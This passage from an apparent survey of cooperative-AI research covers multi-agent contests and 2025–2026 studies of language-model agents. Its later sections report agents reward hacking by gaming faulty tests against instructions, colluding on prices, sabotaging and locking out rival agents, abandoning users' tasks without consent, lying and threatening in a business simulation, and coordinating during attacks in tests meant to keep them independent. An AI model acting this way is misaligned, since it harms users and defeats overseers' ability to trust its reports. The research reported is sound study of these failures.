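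Leibo and colleagues concluded that agents will need to balance selfishness and concern for the group according to the situation. Advantage Alignment was later designed to do roughly this. Leibo's team trained each version only once per game, so any single number in the table could be partly due to luck. The general pattern is more reliable because it held for all three algorithms.

### Melting Pot 2.0 and the 2023 contest

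Melting Pot 2.0 expanded the collection to more than 50 game worlds and more than 250 scenarios. It also let players have different roles, such as predator and prey, with different views of the game and different actions. The researchers trained each of their comparison agents three times per game instead of once.

Some reported Melting Pot results don't include the test scenarios. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, trained and scored its agents in four of the game worlds without them. Its scores therefore measure how well agents cooperate with their training partners, not with the unfamiliar partners that Melting Pot was designed to test.

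In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored a public contest that used four of the games, including Clean Up. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, on 51 scenarios that the organisers had kept back, though for ten days the teams had been able to see their scores on 12 of them and adjust their agents. Eight teams beat the best agents from the Melting Pot 2.0 paper.

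The winning entry in the contest used a set of hand-written rules for each game. Its programs could tell focal agents from background agents, find the shortest route to a goal and avoid attacks. The team improved them by watching where they failed. Because people wrote the rules, the win is little evidence of whether agents can learn to cooperate.

Trivedi and colleagues found that many of the leading teams had scored well at the expense of the background agents, which were left with low returns. In one video, two focal agents kill the only background agent and then divide the territory between themselves. The top two teams also ranked highest because of their results in a few games, and did very poorly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams game by game, used more varied scenarios and counted the welfare of all players.

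*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis, supports their doubts. Tešić and colleagues labelled each scenario with the social abilities it seemed to demand and estimated how much of each ability every entry had. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that demanded none of these abilities, and some lower-ranked entries were better at particular kinds of cooperation. These estimates depend on the labels, which the team wants to improve. The contest entries date from 2023, so the results don't show how well newer methods would do.

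### Concordia and language-model agents

The successor contest, in 2024, replaced games played on a map with situations described in words. It used Concordia, a Google DeepMind platform in which agents say in ordinary language what they want to do and a program called the game master decides what happens. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe five kinds of situation:

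- merchants haggle over the price of fruit;
- friends try to meet at the same pub, although they prefer different pubs and some close without warning;
- workers decide whether to join a strike that succeeds only if enough of them take part;
- the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers satisfied;
- contestants on a reality show talk before playing the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or a stag hunt.

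The organisers tried to close the loophole in Melting Pot's scoring. They designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains it shared with others. They included some uncooperative co-players to see whether agents would notice when their partners would not cooperate. As before, the final scenarios differed from those available during development, and the agents being tested were sometimes a majority of the group and sometimes a minority.

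Every entry had to use the same language model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Contestants wrote only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and decide what to ask the model. This kept teams with more money from winning by using a stronger model.

The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. On a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario to the highest, the average was 0.426. Results varied widely, and in one scenario the average was close to 0.9. Only five agents did clearly better than the "rational agent", a comparison agent supplied for the contest.

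Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to need. Labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered an agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents outperformed the comparison agent mainly at persuasion, while the worst were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The effects of individual skills are hard to separate because there were only 14 final scenarios and many needed several skills at once.

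Smith and colleagues also found agents that lost track of their goal, made selfish choices or failed to follow the strategy in their own code. The researchers often attribute these failures to the underlying model, which sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. Several contestants said their agents had scored much higher during development, so overfitting is another likely cause.

Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so the contest is weak evidence of what the best models of 2026 can do. But more capable models do not necessarily cooperate more. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once.

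### Why rankings reward spite

The way a contest picks a winner can also discourage cooperation, as Caspar Oesterheld argues in *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (Cooperative AI Foundation, July 2026). If a contest paid entrants in proportion to their points, they would gain nothing by harming each other. Most contests reward rank instead, so an entrant can gain by lowering a rival's score. For example, an entrant with 300 points can overtake a rival with 320 by reducing the rival's score by 30, even if doing so lowers its own by 5.

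Oesterheld guesses that the problem is small in a simple repeated prisoner's dilemma, which offers few ways to hurt a co-player at little loss to oneself, and larger in complex games. The problem also matters more when there are fewer entrants, and with only two, the contest is zero-sum whatever game they play.

The remedy is to split the entrants at random into two groups. Each entrant plays only against members of the other group, and the organisers rank it only against members of its own. No entrant then plays anyone it is competing with for a place. This gives the organisers less information, since with 40 entrants each would meet 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders could also restore the incentive by publishing a combined ranking, so Oesterheld suggests that organisers might release less detail about the scores.

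In the 2023 contest, teams played the organisers' background agents and not each other, so spite of this kind does not explain the behaviour there. The background agents did badly because their losses did not count. Spite was a greater risk in the Concordia contest, because its leading agents played one another in a final round that decided the winner.

### Training against rational adversaries

Training agents with varied co-players helps correct the weaknesses that better tests reveal. Weis and colleagues found this with randomly drawn strategies in the prisoner's dilemma. In larger games, though, most random strategies achieve nothing, so developers need a way to find useful training partners.

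In zero-sum games, agents that train against copies of themselves find and correct their own weaknesses, because each gains by finding the other's. When agents share a reward, each does better by avoiding its partner's weaknesses, so the weaknesses remain. One possible solution is adversarial training, in which a second agent, the adversary, learns to minimize the first agent's reward while the first learns to cope.

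Training an agent against an adversary that minimizes its reward fails in cooperative games because the adversary can refuse to cooperate. In a game much like one in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025), both players get 1 if they both choose left or both choose right, and 0 if one chooses left and the other right. The adversary can also quit, which gives both players −1. Since quitting gives the lowest reward, the adversary always quits, and the first agent learns nothing because its choice doesn't affect the reward.

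Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best reply to something a partner might do. Quitting is never a best reply, so the constraint rules it out. The adversary can still go right when the first agent usually goes left. The first agent therefore learns to choose each side half the time, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against any rational partner.

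Rational policy gradient enforces this rule by adding a third agent, the manipulator. The adversary trains almost entirely with the manipulator and tries only to maximise its own reward. The manipulator uses opponent shaping, much as LOLA does, to steer the adversary towards policies that work badly with the first agent. Developers discard the manipulator after training.

Lauffer and colleagues tried several versions of the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together in a small kitchen. A pair trained in the ordinary way scored 240. The new method found a rational partner with which one of these cooks scored only 4.6. The cook had learned to expect both players to move around the kitchen clockwise, but the partner moved anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way.

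Another version trains two policies, each to do well with a copy of itself but badly with the other. The aim is to find different ways of playing and to make both policies more adaptable. In the same kitchen, an earlier method without the rationality rule scored 240 when each policy played with its copy and 1.25 when the two policies played together. The second score was low because cooks sabotaged their partner by standing in front of the plates. With the rule, both scores were 240, so this kitchen allows few truly incompatible strategies. In a kitchen where one cook must pass ingredients to the other, agents trained this way did almost perfectly in the receiving role with every partner tested. Ordinary agents often scored close to zero with partners trained by a different method.

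The same version did much worse in a game where two players each collect a coin without seeing where the other is, and earn a point if the colours match. Its agents averaged 0.98 in training but 0.25 against the strongest rational attack, hardly better than the 0.16 of ordinary agents. A third version still scored 0.84 against its strongest attack. It trains agents with partners they handle badly but another agent handles well, so they always have something to learn. Which version works best seems to depend on the game.

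The method is slow because, like LOLA, it needs second derivatives. The two-policy version took about six times as long as ordinary training, and most of the networks were tiny. There is also no proof that the adversary always ends up rational.

A bigger limitation for mixed-motive games is that a rational co-player may still be selfish. Lauffer and colleagues found that the rationality rule changed nothing in Chicken. The adversary always drove straight on, and the first agent learned to swerve. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a rational adversary would always defect, and the first agent would learn to do the same. The two-policy version worked in a small mixed-motive game where the players preferred different ways of coordinating. Its two policies settled on the game's two equilibria, while without the rule one of them turned to sabotage. However, mutual cooperation is not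 an equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

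## Language-model agents and the risks of cooperation, 2025 to 2026

By 2025, companies were using language models as agents that trade and carry out tasks for people, and these agents were beginning to interact with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report, describes three ways groups of agents can fail.

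Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following American rules, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian ones. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

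Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. This definition covers overfishing as well as wars and lawsuits. The report cites GovSim, a 2024 test in which language models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of runs.

Collusion is cooperation that harms others or defeats a rule meant to keep the agents independent. German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. The algorithms raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets overall, which strongly suggests that they had learned to collude.

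Hammond and colleagues also name seven factors that make these failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in groups, and weak security.

### Do capable agents cooperate unaided?

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because there the agents' own goals are at odds with the outcome people want, and more capable agents are better at pursuing their goals.

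In 2025, Li and Shirado found that models trained for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. The same year, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models become free-riders in repeated games where players can contribute to a shared pot. Emanuel Tewolde, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, summarises both findings for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

Reasoning may not fully explain why recent models defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that they consistently defect in social dilemmas played once, whether or not they reason before answering. Of the six models tested, only the oldest, GPT-4o, often cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that all recent models, even those that don't reason at length, learn from text in which earlier models reason.

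These results are less alarming than they sound. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points, and defecting does that in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, so the models were following instructions competently. But the results still count against the hope that competence alone will produce cooperation.

### Four cooperation mechanisms compared

A cooperation mechanism is a rule or service that makes it in each agent's interest to cooperate without changing the agent's goals. CoopEval compares four such mechanisms. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

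- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's past partners, and so on.
- **Mediation.** A player can hand its decision to a mediator whose rule is public. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate, and otherwise defects for whoever did. Two players who delegate get 2 each, and neither risks ending up with 0.
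- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2, defecting against a cooperator brings 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector brings 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does.

The agents write the mediators' rules and the contracts themselves. Each proposes one, they vote, and each then decides whether to use the winner.

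Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, then each mechanism has an equilibrium in which all threats are credible and players get the payoffs of the better outcome. For repetition and reputation, play must also be likely enough to continue, and the proof for reputation requires the fuller record. The proof uses strategies like grim trigger, with the original equilibrium as the punishment. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so we can't predict from the theorem which one real agents will reach.

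The researchers had six models play one another in every combination, three times each. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They made more than 50,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. In the scores below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

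| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common, as they might if users switched to more successful agents. Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the one model that sometimes cooperates. With a mechanism, selection favours models that cooperate well. This is encouraging, but the simulation only changes the proportions of six existing models, so it can't produce a new agent designed to exploit the mechanism.

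Repetition helps much less when partners keep changing. The score falls from 0.587 to 0.321, and to 0.227 when agents get the fuller record. The models apparently couldn't use the extra history, which in theory should help by separating players who defected to punish a cheat from those who simply cheated. Under reputation, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, although that gave them less reason to protect their reputation. It is therefore doubtful that they understood the incentives reputation creates.

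Contracts produced the highest average score but split the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would get if everyone cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 0.450.

Tewolde cautions that the ranking may not hold for the four kinds of mechanism in general, since the study tested only one or two versions of each. Reputation might work better if agents could first agree on how to judge an agent's record. Contracts need enforceable payments, and mediation needs a third party everyone trusts, so neither is available everywhere. Tewolde and colleagues also note that the same mechanisms could help agents collude against outsiders.

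### One agent for everyone or one agent each

CoopEval's players see a table of payoffs, but agents working for users have to discover that their users' requests compete. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this problem in 77 scenarios. In these, researchers shared a computing budget, programmers needed changes merged before a deadline, urgent patients needed appointments at a full clinic, and groups shared a food order or a booking. In each case, either a single agent, called the coordinator, served everyone or each person had a separate agent.

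Separate agents did worse than the coordinator in all four settings, even when they could talk to each other. With Claude Opus 5, they reached 30% of the best possible result on the shared budget, compared with 64% for the coordinator. The gap was smaller for the programmers, at 81% for separate agents against 92% for the coordinator, and for the clinic, where separate agents succeeded for 70.5% of patients and the coordinator for 84.3%. In the shared orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as paying a larger share so that others paid less, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did.

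The causes differed between settings. On the shared budget, many agents never acted. As groups grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents acted too freely, cancelling or shrinking other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a run can score well overall while agents treat individual users badly.

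In the shared orders, agents often acted before reading their messages. Someone had sent the special request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of runs, but the message had reached that agent's working context in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of these cases, compared with 45.5% in reruns without the check.

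More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 69.5% of the time when they could message one another and 81.0% of the time when they couldn't but still had shared patient notes.

The coordinator has the advantage of seeing every user's request at once, so competing interests don't explain the whole gap. Better organisation can also close it. On the shared budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader instructed to put the most valuable work first. Groups of four and eight then did better than the coordinator, although each user kept a separate agent. But when agents from different companies meet, there may be nobody with the authority to appoint a leader.

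### Teams with a shared goal

Agents with the same owner and the same goal can still neglect something important. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

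The agents could not meet both the safety target and the cost target, so they had to choose between them. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Reaching the 95% safety target would require treating 27 of them, at $4,000 each. With the other 73 patients discharged at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient, which is over the cost target.

Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. In ten consulting tasks, clear gaps appeared mainly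 with the older Opus 4.1. Neither a model's general ability nor its behaviour in one team task is a good guide to its behaviour in another.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents programming in a team stuck to their own part of the code and were less likely than single agents to test the whole program or fix a danger they had noticed. Single agents scored 24 points higher on safety, averaged over the five models. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This statistical association does not prove causation, and on the news task it held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

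Group chats and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most effective measure was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this brought every model back to the range of single agents. On the news task, it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

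The study treats the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one. That is reasonable for sepsis, where the instructions describe a missed case as fatal, but it is a judgment about priorities that wouldn't suit every task.

### How cheating spreads

The sepsis teams suffered because agents paid too little attention to one another's work, but attention can also do harm. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how work is graded to pass. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass that test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

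When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. The cause was a sentence telling the team agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid showed that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated, and only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

Seeing others cheat had a larger effect. In the team experiment, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly, because a rejected cheat still shows agents how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

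Warnings worked if they came before the system accepted a cheat. After an honest teammate warned them, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat carried no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

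The effect also depends on the model. The first 14 experiments used only GPT-5.6-luna. The effect appeared in every other OpenAI model tested and in two small open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Claude models are not immune in general, however. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

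Vaid's agents gained nothing from one another's cheating, so their behaviour was closer to imitation than to collusion. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes more direct evidence of collusion, from markets in which three to eight Claude agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one used a public list to match prices to the penny. The matching alone is weaker evidence of collusion, because competition also pushes sellers of identical goods towards one price. The explicit agreements clearly show agents cooperating successfully at their customers' expense, which the 2020 agenda's hypothesis about the benefits of cooperative skill has to account for.

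### Turf wars and truces

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents receive incompatible instructions. Three copies of a Claude model, at first unaware of each other, each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. The researchers watched for four hours and ran the test 120 times per model.

Agents running on every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, often after apologising, undoing the damage and asking a human to decide. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked out the others or the agents never settled the conflict.

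The truces became more common in newer models, which seems to support the view that capable models learn to cooperate. But Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, so on a real system the damage might come before the truce. Some Mythos 5 agents ended the conflict by holding a contest between the three versions of the program. The losers gave up the tasks their users had set them, though the users had not agreed to this.

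### What training agents together might teach them

AI companies could try to remove these faults by training agents in groups. In an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argued that each way of doing this has its own risk.

Training agents to work under a coordinating agent can teach them to defer to the group, even when the group is doing something wrong. This training also rewards short messages, which people may find harder to read. Rewarding each agent for its contribution to a joint task can encourage it to claim credit falsely or hide its work from teammates. Competitive training can teach agents to exploit others.

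Anderson's best evidence is about competition. In a simulated business contest, Claude agents lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

The evidence about deference is less clear. In incidents disclosed in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents coordinated during attacks on outside targets, in tests that should have kept them independent. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinator was an important cause in its case. But its agents probably found one another's messages only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged behaviour that had already begun. When Anderson wrote, it was also unclear how much alignment training the models had received,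 and outside investigations were still under way.

Adding an AI monitor to training would not necessarily help, because if bad behaviour still earns a high reward, agents have a reason to hide it better. Training for reciprocity, as Piche and colleagues did with Advantage Alignment, might avoid both blind deference and exploitation, but their agents played only small two-player games.

The remedies can also conflict. The sepsis teams needed agents to go beyond their assigned tasks, while the agents in the turf wars needed to stop pursuing theirs. An agent that resists a cheating majority must also be able to accept correction from its teammates.

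### The 2026 research fund

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced a fund of up to $10 million in June 2026. That is about three times the total of the grants the Foundation lists up to December 2024. ARIA is a British government research agency, and Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation. Researchers could apply for up to $300,000 or, in a higher tier, up to $1 million. Applications closed on 9 August, and the Foundation expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026.

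The call is for research on large populations of agents with many different owners. Its four priorities are realistic test environments, such as simulated markets; research on how groups of agents gain abilities or become unstable; stress tests of systems for identity, reputation and commitment; and ways to monitor deployed agents and limit the harm they do together.
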